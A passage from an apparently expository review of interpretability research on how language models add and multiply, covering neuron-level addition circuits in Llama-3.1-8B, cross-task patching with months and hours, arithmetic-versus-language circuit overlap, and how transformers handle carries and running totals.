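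A search like this can mislead because, with enough freedom, it may find directions that change the answer when altered, even though the model doesn't normally store the quantity there. Testing on new pairs of prompts only partly guards against this. Moving values from one task to another is a more convincing test, because the search didn't use those combinations.

### Moving values between sums and months

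When Feucht and colleagues patched the results of sums such as "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model gave the matching month about as often as it answers comparable questions correctly without patching. Such patches worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three kinds of calendar or clock question.

They also patched in the reverse direction, from month questions into ordinary sums. In more than 60% of cases the model then gave the expected number or that number plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer produced different numbers. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but patching produced 9 from the first and 21 from the second. So at layer 18 the model still represents the answer as a number, not yet converted to a month.

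Some of the model's mistakes happen after it has added correctly, when it fails to turn the sum into a month. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch still brought out the right sum (here 30) 63% of the time. How the model converts sums into months is unknown. It doesn't appear to have a general method for taking remainders, because it did badly on explicit questions like "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?".

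When the researchers patched from weekdays into sums, the numbers came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Because they chose the numbering after seeing the results, I would put less weight on the weekdays than on months and hours, where the obvious numbering worked.

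The later experiment used steering, in which researchers set an internal quantity to a chosen value. They trained probes only on sums to read the angle of the result on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Then they used the probes' directions to change those angles while the model answered the other questions. For example, "What is four months after March?" amounts to 3 + 4 = 7, so changing the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, this worked well in every task.

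But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. The results also varied between prompts, and steering largely failed for "three months after January". Several of the researchers are at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the magnified circles. Such a strong intervention is good evidence about what the later layers can read, but weaker evidence about what they normally rely on. The patching experiments avoid this problem because they used values from real runs at their natural strength.

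### How 28 neurons add 18 and 4

Feucht and colleagues took the vector that each MLP neuron in layer 18 adds to the residual stream and measured how much of it lies along the directions that carry the answer to a sum. They kept the neurons that scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left 28 of roughly 14,300. The same procedure gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28. They picked the threshold by eye, so the number 28 is somewhat arbitrary, but the overlap is striking because they ran the search separately for each task.

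As the sum increases, each of these neurons fires in a repeating pattern. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle of the same period. The researchers' example is "four hours after 18:00", which needs 18 + 4 = 22:

| Period | 18 leaves | 4 leaves | The sum leaves | Angle on the circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
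| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° |

The numbers below 100 that fit all four rows are 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82. The circle of period 50 separates them because they leave different remainders when divided by 50 (2, 22, 42, 12 and 32).

A group of neurons can together represent the sum's place on its circle, even if no single neuron does. Each neuron's output is like an arrow with a fixed direction and a length that depends on how strongly the neuron fires. A negative response reverses the arrow. The group's arrows add up to one that points to roughly the right place. For example, an arrow pointing to 108° and another of the same length pointing to 180° add up to one pointing to 144°, the place for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

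The neurons combine information about both inputs by multiplying two values. In 17 of the 28 neurons, at least for questions about hours, one value depends mostly on the starting point and the other mostly on the amount to add. In one neuron of period 5, one value responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron therefore responds to six hours after 15:00, where the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. The two neurons of period 2 separate odd sums from even ones. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to the answers just above and below the right one.

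Switching off all 28 did much more damage:

| Questions | Full model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in that layer's MLP | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

These 28 neurons evidently account for most of what layer 18's MLP contributes to addition. But both tests left the other 31 layers and all the attention heads intact, so they don't show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. The neurons can't identify every sum in the test. The sums went up to 200, and 50 and 150, for example, are at the same point on every circle whose period is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Other parts of the model must tell such pairs apart. The model can also do some addition without the 28 neurons,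 since it still got about a quarter of the sums and half of the questions about hours right.

With only the 28 neurons left in the MLP, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers. The researchers take this as a sign that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

New wordings gave mixed results. On a rephrased question about weekdays, removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 95% to 50%, and accuracy was 98% when keeping only them in that layer. On a question about what time a flight would leave, the full model got 39% right. Removing the 28 neurons lowered this to 23%, but keeping only them lowered it to 20%, so the rest of the layer mattered at least as much on that question.

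### Heuristics or rotation

Individually, these neurons look like heuristic neurons. For example, a neuron that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 follows a rule about remainders, of the kind Nikankin and colleagues catalogued. But as a group, the neurons look much more like addition by rotation. Each neuron's period and the direction of its arrow are enough to predict roughly what it contributes to any sum, whereas a loose collection of heuristics has no such short description. *Modular Arithmetic* reaches a similar view after finding separate circuits for each digit, and concludes that the models' method is far more organised than earlier work suggested.

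I think this result favours rotation, at least for one layer of one model, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Nikankin and colleagues looked at neurons across half the layers of a closely related model, and those outside layer 18 may be less orderly. The result also doesn't confirm the Clock, because arrows can add up to the right angle without following the Clock's formula exactly. It may also help explain why Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which had no circles of period 20 or 50, described sums less well in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J.

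### Finding the neurons in ordinary text

Feucht and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, so they could only find sharing between those tasks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B mattered most for predicting the next token in ten million passages, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. A program then grouped neurons that often mattered together. On new passages, the researchers checked whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether the prediction survived when they removed nearly everything else from the MLPs of the same layers.

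The model uses one of the groups, eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, for addition. After the text "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model's next word is "three", but without these neurons it is "four". The model needs to calculate 43 − 40 here, although nobody has asked for a calculation. Another group, 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, is used for multiplication and division. It helps the model complete 799 = 17 × 47 and convert kilometres into miles.

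This is good evidence that the reuse extends beyond prompts written for an experiment, but it is less independent than it seems. The two studies share three authors, and Shilov and colleagues added half a million prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. Their program also puts each neuron into only one group at a time, so it would tend to separate addition from multiplication even if the two shared some neurons. The separation is still probably real, because Nikankin and colleagues also found many neurons that matter to only one operation.

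Shilov and colleagues checked their quick estimate against the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. The 40 highest-ranked neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 for sums and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

Earlier studies had found hints of the same kind of sharing in other models. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as Monday into Tuesday. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers found features for an item's position modulo 10 and used them to steer the model on different sequences. Sharing was partial in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), where a circuit for continuing a list of months kept 80% of the performance on months but only 44% on numerals and 32% on number words.

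None of this shows that other models have anything like the 28 neurons, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. Finding circles in a model's number vectors would not show this either, because Fu and colleagues showed that such patterns can be present without being usable.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit for bare sums failed on word problems and Python code. This left open whether the model adds differently in those cases or only brings the numbers together by a different route. Naganna and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question.

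They ranked the MLP neurons at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, by their effect on the answer, with separate rankings for symbols, word problems and code. Then they kept the neurons near the top of all three lists. The lists overlapped most when they held 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as they grew longer. This suggests that the three tasks share a core of high-ranked neurons, and that lower-ranked neurons are more specialised.

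When the researchers replaced all the other late MLP neurons with their average values, the shared ones were almost enough for addition and subtraction, provided the lists held about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division improved more gradually. Replacing only the shared neurons made faithfulness drop quickly, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Probes could first read the answer at the same layer in all three forms (layer 19 in Llama-3-8B).

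The model most likely uses much the same neurons to add in all three forms, and Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit probably failed because of the route information takes to those neurons. These tests left the attention heads and early layers intact, so they don't measure how similar the routes are.

The shared neurons may not do exactly the same job in each form. Naganna and colleagues labelled every shared neuron with the types of rule it follows and compared the labels across forms. For addition, 54% of the neurons had the same labels in all three forms, but the average over the four operations was only 31%. Most of the remaining neurons kept some of their labels, and the labelling is loose enough to cause some of the differences. Even so, "form-invariant" is a better description of which neurons matter than of what they do. The result covers only Llama 3 models and answers below 1,000.

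### Separate from language?

A part of the network could serve for symbols, words and code because it is a general language-processing part that happens to be useful for sums as well. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models, three from the Qwen3 family plus Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The tasks included:

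- calculations such as 2 × 12 + 3, in digits or in words
- writing out such an expression in words without calculating it
- saying which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first
- choosing between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she".

For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the largest estimated effect as its circuit. They compared circuits by overlap (the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either) and by how well one task's circuit could do another task. The table gives the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, with a row for each circuit and a column for each task. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that make the right answer less likely.

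| Circuit for | Digits | Words | Writing out | Operator order | Is/are | He/she |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Writing out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Operator order | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Is/are | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
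| He/she | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The circuits for calculating in digits and in words have relatively high overlap and are almost interchangeable. Neither is useful for grammar. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models process language and arithmetic with largely separate circuits.

The raw scores are less clear-cut than that conclusion, because the separation is stronger in one direction than in the other. The is/are circuit scores 0.24 on calculations in digits, 40% of the calculation circuit's own score. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are similar (0.23 against 0.58), and in that model the calculation circuit also scores 0.25 on is/are. Arithmetic seems to need some connections that grammar also uses.

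The circuit for writing out an expression reaches 0.48 on calculations, although its own task involves none. This is harder to reconcile with a dedicated arithmetic component. Kisako and colleagues found less of this cross-task performance when they cut each circuit down to the smallest one that still did its own task well. The larger circuit had probably included connections it didn't need.

The circuit for working out operator order does no better on calculations than the is/are circuit does. The calculation circuit scores 0.36 on operator order, but the grammar circuits score about the same, so this isn't evidence of sharing. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, such as the 2 in "2 * 5", which makes partial success easy. They suspect that the models don't parse an expression step by step as people do, and may compute several terms at once. These results are evidence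 against a single component that handles arithmetic from reading the expression to giving the result. A component that only adds could still exist, because adding doesn't require knowing which operation comes first.

#### What circuits can and cannot show

An earlier paper, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), compared five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, with five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. The typical overlap between tasks of different kinds was 0.11, but between two tasks about form it was still only 0.15. Low overlap is therefore normal and is weak evidence that two abilities are separate.

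In Llama-3 8B, simple arithmetic had an average overlap of 0.09 with the tasks about form. It didn't overlap especially much with choosing a plausible end year for a war that began in 1842 either, although both tasks involve numbers. This is some evidence against a general number-processing part.

Testing one task's circuit on another task is more informative, and by this measure Hanna and colleagues did find a division between two kinds of task. Scores were typically 0.11 between different tasks about form and 0.14 between different tasks of the other kind, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between tasks of different kinds. Kisako and colleagues' result fits this pattern. On this evidence, arithmetic is about as separate from grammar as other uses of language are.

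Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found, in every model, included all the MLP layers. The MLP of layer 18 is therefore part of the circuits for grammar as well as the circuit for sums. Like Kisako and colleagues, they treated each MLP layer as a single unit in their main analysis. The 28 neurons are a tiny part of one such unit, so we can't tell from these circuits whether the neurons are specific to arithmetic.

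*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) deleted individual parameters that matter for mathematical problems but not for general language. The models lost their mathematical reasoning but kept most of their general language ability. Mathematics must therefore depend on some parameters that ordinary language doesn't need. But the method selects parameters for exactly this property, and some of them may have been used to understand or plan a solution rather than calculate it.

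### The four tests for short sums

Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to having a component for addition, and its 28 neurons are the best example of reuse across tasks. The model uses them for sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours, and moving their values from one task to another has predictable effects. An example from Shilov and colleagues suggests that neurons in the same place are also used when a sentence only implies a calculation. The 28 neurons serve addition and perhaps subtraction, but multiplication relies largely on other neurons. A model also may not use such neurons whenever they would help. The small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied could add 5 and 8 perfectly, but often accepted 16 as the answer when checking someone else's work.

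The result gives a more precise location than any earlier researchers had found in a large language model, but only for one step of the computation. The heads that fetch the operands and the layers that turn the sum into an answer are elsewhere.

The evidence only partly supports necessity. Performance drops sharply, from 95% to 24%, when the neurons are set to zero, but it would fall to almost nothing if the model could not do without them. Some of the drop may also come from the zeroing itself, since, as Hanna and colleagues warn, zero can be an unusual value for a neuron. This is less of a worry here because many of the 28 neurons swing between positive and negative values as the sum changes.

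Whether the machinery is specific to arithmetic remains open, and this is the most important test of the idea of a built-in calculator. Feucht and colleagues switched the neurons off only during sums and questions about the calendar and the clock. An obvious next experiment is to switch them off while the model reads ordinary text and see whether its predictions get worse where no addition is needed. Shilov and colleagues did something similar for grammar. They found a group of neurons that makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an", and 99.7% of the passages in which the group was both necessary and sufficient ended in "an". A similar count for their addition group would help a lot to settle the question. Nostalgebraist's made-up arithmetics would be another good test.

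I conclude that Llama-3.1-8B probably has an addition component for numbers up to about 100, but that no large language model has yet been shown to have an arithmetic component. Even the claim about addition depends on the outcome of the specificity test. It also doesn't cover long numbers, for which the model has to add several groups of digits and carry correctly between them.

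## Carries and running totals

The addition mechanisms that researchers have traced in large models handle short sums, mostly ones with single-token answers. A model that produces the whole answer in one forward pass may not need to represent a carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough estimate of 36 + 59, for example, already included the carried 10. A longer answer takes several tokens, which the model writes from left to right, so it has to account for each carry before it writes the digits that the carry comes from.

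The sums 4445 + 5555 = 10000 and 4444 + 5555 = 9999 differ in only one units digit, but their answers have no digit in common. In both, the tens, hundreds and thousands columns each add up to 9, so a carry from the units column would pass through all of them. The units column therefore determines whether the answer starts with 1 or 9.

Long chains like this are rare. Two random digits add up to exactly 9 in 10% of cases, to less in 45% and to more in 45%. The next column to the right is therefore enough to determine whether there is a carry in 90% of cases, the next two columns in 99%, and the next three in 99.9%. A model can get most random sums right without learning to pass a carry along a chain, and few of the sums in ordinary text would show that it hadn't learned this.

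### Small networks that carry

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, took apart a one-layer transformer that they had trained on five-digit addition, with one token per digit and the answer in the usual order. It calculates each digit of the answer more or less separately. For the thousands digit, three attention heads read three different columns:

- One reads the thousands column and supplies the last digit of its sum.
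- One reads the hundreds column and registers whether it reaches 10, equals 9 or does neither.
- One reads the tens column and registers whether it reaches 10.

These results have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each, though they didn't test this. When they switched off the first head, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Switching off either of the other two raised it only to 0.08.

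This network takes into account at most two columns to the right of the digit it is computing. It can add 45 and 55, where the carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, but it is unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two such columns.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes how larger networks overcome this. The researchers trained 46 small models, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60% of the training examples to include more rare cases, such as long chains of carries. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes each on a million test problems.

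The method the researchers worked out from these models also gives each column one of three values: 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, and U (uncertain) if they add up to 9. A column marked U takes the value of the column to its right. The units column is never uncertain, because nothing carries into it, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0.

| Sum | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Carry out of the thousands |
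| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4445 + 5555 | U | U | U | 1 | 1 |
| 4444 + 5555 | U | U | U | 0 | 0 |

With this method, a network can combine neighbouring columns in any grouping, whereas the school method has to start at the right. For instance, it can combine the two columns on the left and the two on the right at the same time, then combine the results. Designers of electronic adders do the same to avoid waiting for a carry to travel through every column. This suits a transformer, which has only a few layers to work out the first digit.

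An automated search found all the parts that the method requires in each of the 27 accurate models that could add. In four models, the researchers also used activation patching to change only the carry that decided one digit of the answer, and only that digit changed. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 parts and replaced the rest with their average values. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 parts instead.

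This is strong evidence for a carry circuit, although no single part of it is essential. Several heads deliver the same carry, so the model can usually do without any one of them. The researchers could not show that any head picks out the column that decides the carry. The circuit is also used for subtraction. One model that could both add and subtract started with 48 parts copied from an addition network. After further training, it used 42 of them for addition and 40 for subtractions with a positive answer, so most served both.

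Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that two-layer networks trained on three-digit sums divide the steps of addition more clearly between their parts. These networks produce all the digits of the answer at once instead of from left to right. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates columns that reach 10 from those that don't. In the second layer, attention heads determine which columns receive a carry, and the MLP then adds the 1.

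Kruthoff tested the last step by switching off the final MLP in six networks. Digits at positions that needed no carry were still right at least about 90% of the time. Where a carry was needed, they were right at most 14% of the time, and almost all the wrong digits were exactly 1 too low because the networks still added the columns but left out the carry.

Kruthoff also looked for signs of this arrangement in three language models with 7 billion parameters. Two of them were Llemma, which got 87% of four-digit additions right, with carrying mistakes making up 64% of its errors, and Zephyr, which got 85% right, with carrying mistakes making up 74%. In some layers of Llemma, the residual stream grouped sums by whether a column needed a carry. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, since it doesn't establish that Llemma uses the grouping.

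### Circuits for units, tens and hundreds

Some ordinary language models also treat the columns of a sum separately, even when they read and write a three-digit number as one token. *Modular Arithmetic* looked for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the pair of digits in one column, and found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, with fairly little overlap.

They then swapped the activity of one circuit between two sums. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231 and 773 to 261 + 512. When the researchers copied the units circuit's activity from the second sum into the first, the first answer became 573, with the 3 from 773 and the other digits unchanged. The table shows how often a swap on addition problems changed only the intended digit.

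| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

Changes this precise would be very unusual if the columns were not separate. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the swap raised the average probability of an answer with only the hundreds digit changed from 0.23% to 45.8%. But the circuits are much larger than the group of 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. About 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer studied in Llama 3 8B belong to one of the circuits for addition. Even with the selection threshold that worked best, the swaps failed about half the time in the two smaller models and more often in the largest.

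The researchers had used sums without carries to find the circuits, so they tested carrying separately. They took the units circuit's activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and copied it into 347 + 231. If the circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. But the model mostly shifted towards 572, which has the new last digit without the carried 1.

So the units circuit calculates a digit without passing the carry to the tens circuit. The researchers conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. The tens circuit might instead work out its own carry from the operands. The swap left the original operands in the residual stream, and those operands produce no carry, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

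### Looking one digit ahead

For models that write one digit at a time, there is a more specific account of what goes wrong. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that when a model writes a digit, it takes into account only that column and the next one to the right. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so there is certainly a carry and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9. Without the units, the model can only guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. (It is 402.)

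The researchers tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on 100 sums of each kind and recorded how often the first digit was right:

| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 9, no carry anywhere | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Exactly 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

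Almost all the mistakes occur where the account predicts. However, a model that had no information about the units and guessed at random would be right only 50% of the time in the last two rows, and one that always guessed the same way would do well in one row and badly in the other. Both models did much better than 50% in both rows, so they must have had some information about the units. A probe also found some of this information in the residual stream while the models were writing the first digit. It could read the last digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy, which is low but above the 10% expected from guessing. The models' lookahead seems to weaken quickly after one digit but not stop completely.

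*Modular Arithmetic* found a similar pattern in the newer Gemma 2 9B, which also writes numbers one digit at a time. While the model was writing the hundreds digit, it had a large hundreds circuit that lasted to the final layer, a tens circuit that was large in only a few layers, and no units circuit.

#### Sums of several numbers

Adding more than two numbers can produce a carry larger than 1. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28. The units can contribute at most 3, so the tens column carries either 2 or 3, and the answer starts with 8 or 9 (it is 901). If the incoming carry can be anything from 0 to m, the carry out of a column is uncertain when its digit sum ends in one of the m highest digits, because only then can the incoming carry raise the sum to the next multiple of 10.

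Baeumel and colleagues use this to predict how often the first digit should be right. They treat every possible column total as equally likely, which gives 97.4% for two numbers and 87.8% for four. But when the digits are random, some totals are more likely than others. With four numbers, a total of 18 is far more common than a total of 0. The last digit of the total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so a share m/10 of all sums is uncertain, and a model that guesses on those gets 1 − m/20 of the first digits right. This gives 95% for two numbers (m = 1) and 85% for four (m = 3).

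The table compares both predictions with the models' accuracy on three-digit numbers, with one solved problem in the prompt.

| Numbers added | Predicted, equal totals | Predicted, random digits | First digit, Gemma | First digit, Mistral | Whole answer, Gemma | Whole answer, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.0% | 73.9% |
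| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% | 54.5% | 43.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 83.9% | 70.8% | 24.5% | 15.5% |

The predictions follow the fall in first-digit accuracy quite well for Gemma and less well for Mistral. They don't explain why the models got so few whole answers right. The units digit of a sum doesn't depend on any carry, yet when adding four numbers, Gemma got it right only 73% of the time and Mistral 66%. These models were also bad at adding a single column of four digits, which more lookahead would not fix.

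#### Where one token ends and the next begins

Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits per token, is the most useful comparison for the gap between short and long sums. On three-digit sums like 246 + 155, where the tens digits add up to 9, it got the first digit of the answer right every time. It had to produce the whole answer in one token, and probes could read all three digits from its residual stream.

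Baeumel and colleagues then gave the model six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. It did well when the hundreds column alone determined the carry into the thousands. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and a carry from the tens passes through them to the thousands.

So Llama-3-8B can take a carry through a column of 9 when all the columns belong to one token, but it often fails when the carry has to cross into a token that it writes before the one the carry comes from. An addition mechanism found in sums with single-token answers may therefore be complete for those sums but not enough for longer ones. The evidence comes from 100 sums of each type and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers say they don't know whether larger models look further ahead. Much newer systems still make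 carrying errors, mostly in borderline columns.

### Running totals in multiplication

Multiplication makes heavier demands. Take 57 × 68, and multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The products that belong to the same column go together, along with the carry from the column to the right:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running total | Digit written | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
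| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 7 × 6 + 5 × 8 = 82 | 5 | 87 | 7 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 5 × 6 = 30 | 8 | 38 | 8 | 3 |
| Thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The answer is 3,876. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 at the right, the running total for column k is

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before. The digit is the last digit of tₖ, and the new carry rₖ is tₖ/10, rounded down. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth column combines four products, and the carry out of it can be as high as 35. A network needs much more than a yes-or-no carry signal to keep track of this.

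Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. All the numbers, including the answer, were written with the units digit first, which is the convenient order. With standard training, a two-layer network got 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the products. Its mistakes were concentrated in the middle digits. If they had been spread evenly over all eight, about 19% of the products would have been entirely right (0.81⁸). The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the other four. A 12-layer network did no better.

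The same two-layer design can learn to multiply if it is trained differently. Bai and colleagues first trained one version on examples that included written working, with partial products and running sums. They removed a little more of this working in each round of training until only the question and the answer were left. The network then got 100% of the products right without writing any steps.

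#### How the successful network does it

The successful network gathers the information for digit products in advance and retrieves it when computing each digit of the answer. The hundreds digit depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry from the tens. While the network processes the second number, first-layer attention heads bring together the digits for these products. At the position of b₀, they attend to a₂ and b₀. At the position of b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. The vectors at those positions then hold the information needed to compute the products. When the network outputs the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to these positions and to others that hold the digit pairs for the tens column.

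Two tests support this account. In the successful network, but not in the failed one, changing one digit of an operand affected the middle digits of the answer as multiplication requires. Linear probes also estimated the running total much more accurately in the successful network. The account explains how the digits reach the right place better than it explains how the network turns them into a total.

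Bai and colleagues used this finding to fix standard training. They attached a simple linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer, and trained the network both to give the right answer and to make the running total predictable from those heads. The network reached 99% accuracy without being given any written working.

A two-layer transformer therefore has enough capacity for the task, but it didn't learn to keep a running total under standard training. Ordinary training doesn't always fail, though. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on multiplication after further training.

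Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, obtained a running total in a simpler way. They trained six-layer networks on a million products of four-digit numbers, with the highest digit first, and put a space token between the digits. The three networks trained with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of the products right, while the one trained without them got 1%. They suggest that the spaces help because each gives the network a position used only to work out the next digit. This explanation still needs testing, because they compared only four networks and because extra positions also let a network do more computation.

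The best network stores the carry as an angle on a ring at the position before each digit, much as other networks store digits. Satariyan and colleagues copied the vector at the position before the thousands digit from one problem into another with the same column sum but a different carry. In up to 84% of cases, the digit changed to the one that the new carry required. Because the column sums matched, the experiment doesn't show whether the ring stores only the carry or the whole running total. The network's remaining mistakes were almost always off by 1, as expected if the angle was slightly wrong.

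### From one column to many

Adding a column by rotation loses the carried 1, so a network that adds this way needs something extra to recover it. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, includes a tiny transformer for ten-digit addition that makes the extra part explicit. It scores each candidate digit k by

cos(gA + ω × carry − ωk),

where gA is the angle for the column's digit sum and ω is 36°, a tenth of a turn. A separate gate sets the carry to about 0 or 1, and a carry of 1 turns the circle one step further.

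A network that detects a carry must also get it to the right column in time. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B help it add two short numbers. To use them on a long sum, the model would have to compute whether the groups of digits further right produce a carry, and get that information to the current position before writing the group there. Researchers have traced the path this information takes in small networks trained for the task, but in large models they have mostly found the points where the process fails.

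Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that carries have to travel far only because transformers are given the digits in a line and a fixed number of layers to process them. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves neighbouring digits. Wei laid out the products of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from the cells around it. The network repeats this step until nothing changes. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it got every test product right at lengths up to 4,096 bits.

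The grid already contains every product of two digits, which leaves the network less to compute, and Wei trained the network directly on the correct next step. Transformers with the same grid and training learned to perform a single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes this failure to attention, which spreads differently over a large grid than over the small ones used in training.

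## From fixed lengths to numbers of any length

A model has a fixed number of layers, so if it used one for each column, it would run out on long sums. *ALTA* (2024) describes a transformer that works this way, with parameters compiled from a program for column addition. It needs N + 2 layers for numbers of N digits, so adding 100-digit numbers would take 102 layers, more than most language models have.

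### What a fixed number of layers can do

This limit is avoidable because each carry is determined by a single column, the nearest one to the right whose digits don't sum to 9. An attention head can pick out one position among many, so a few layers could in principle find that column at any distance.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth and width can add two numbers of any length n, as long as its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of n. Precision here means the number of bits that the network uses for each internal value. It takes about log₂ n bits to tell n positions apart, which is only 17 bits for 100,000 positions. The size of network that they proved sufficient depends on the task:

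| Task | Precision grows with log n | Precision stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two n-digit numbers | fixed size | width growing as n² |
| Adding many n-digit numbers | fixed size | no power of n is enough |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | width growing as n² | no power of n is enough |

Real networks have fixed precision, so each has some limit on the length of the numbers it can handle. But Feng and colleagues treat ordinary 32-bit precision as enough for inputs of about 100,000 tokens, so depth and precision don't explain why a model fails at 20 digits.

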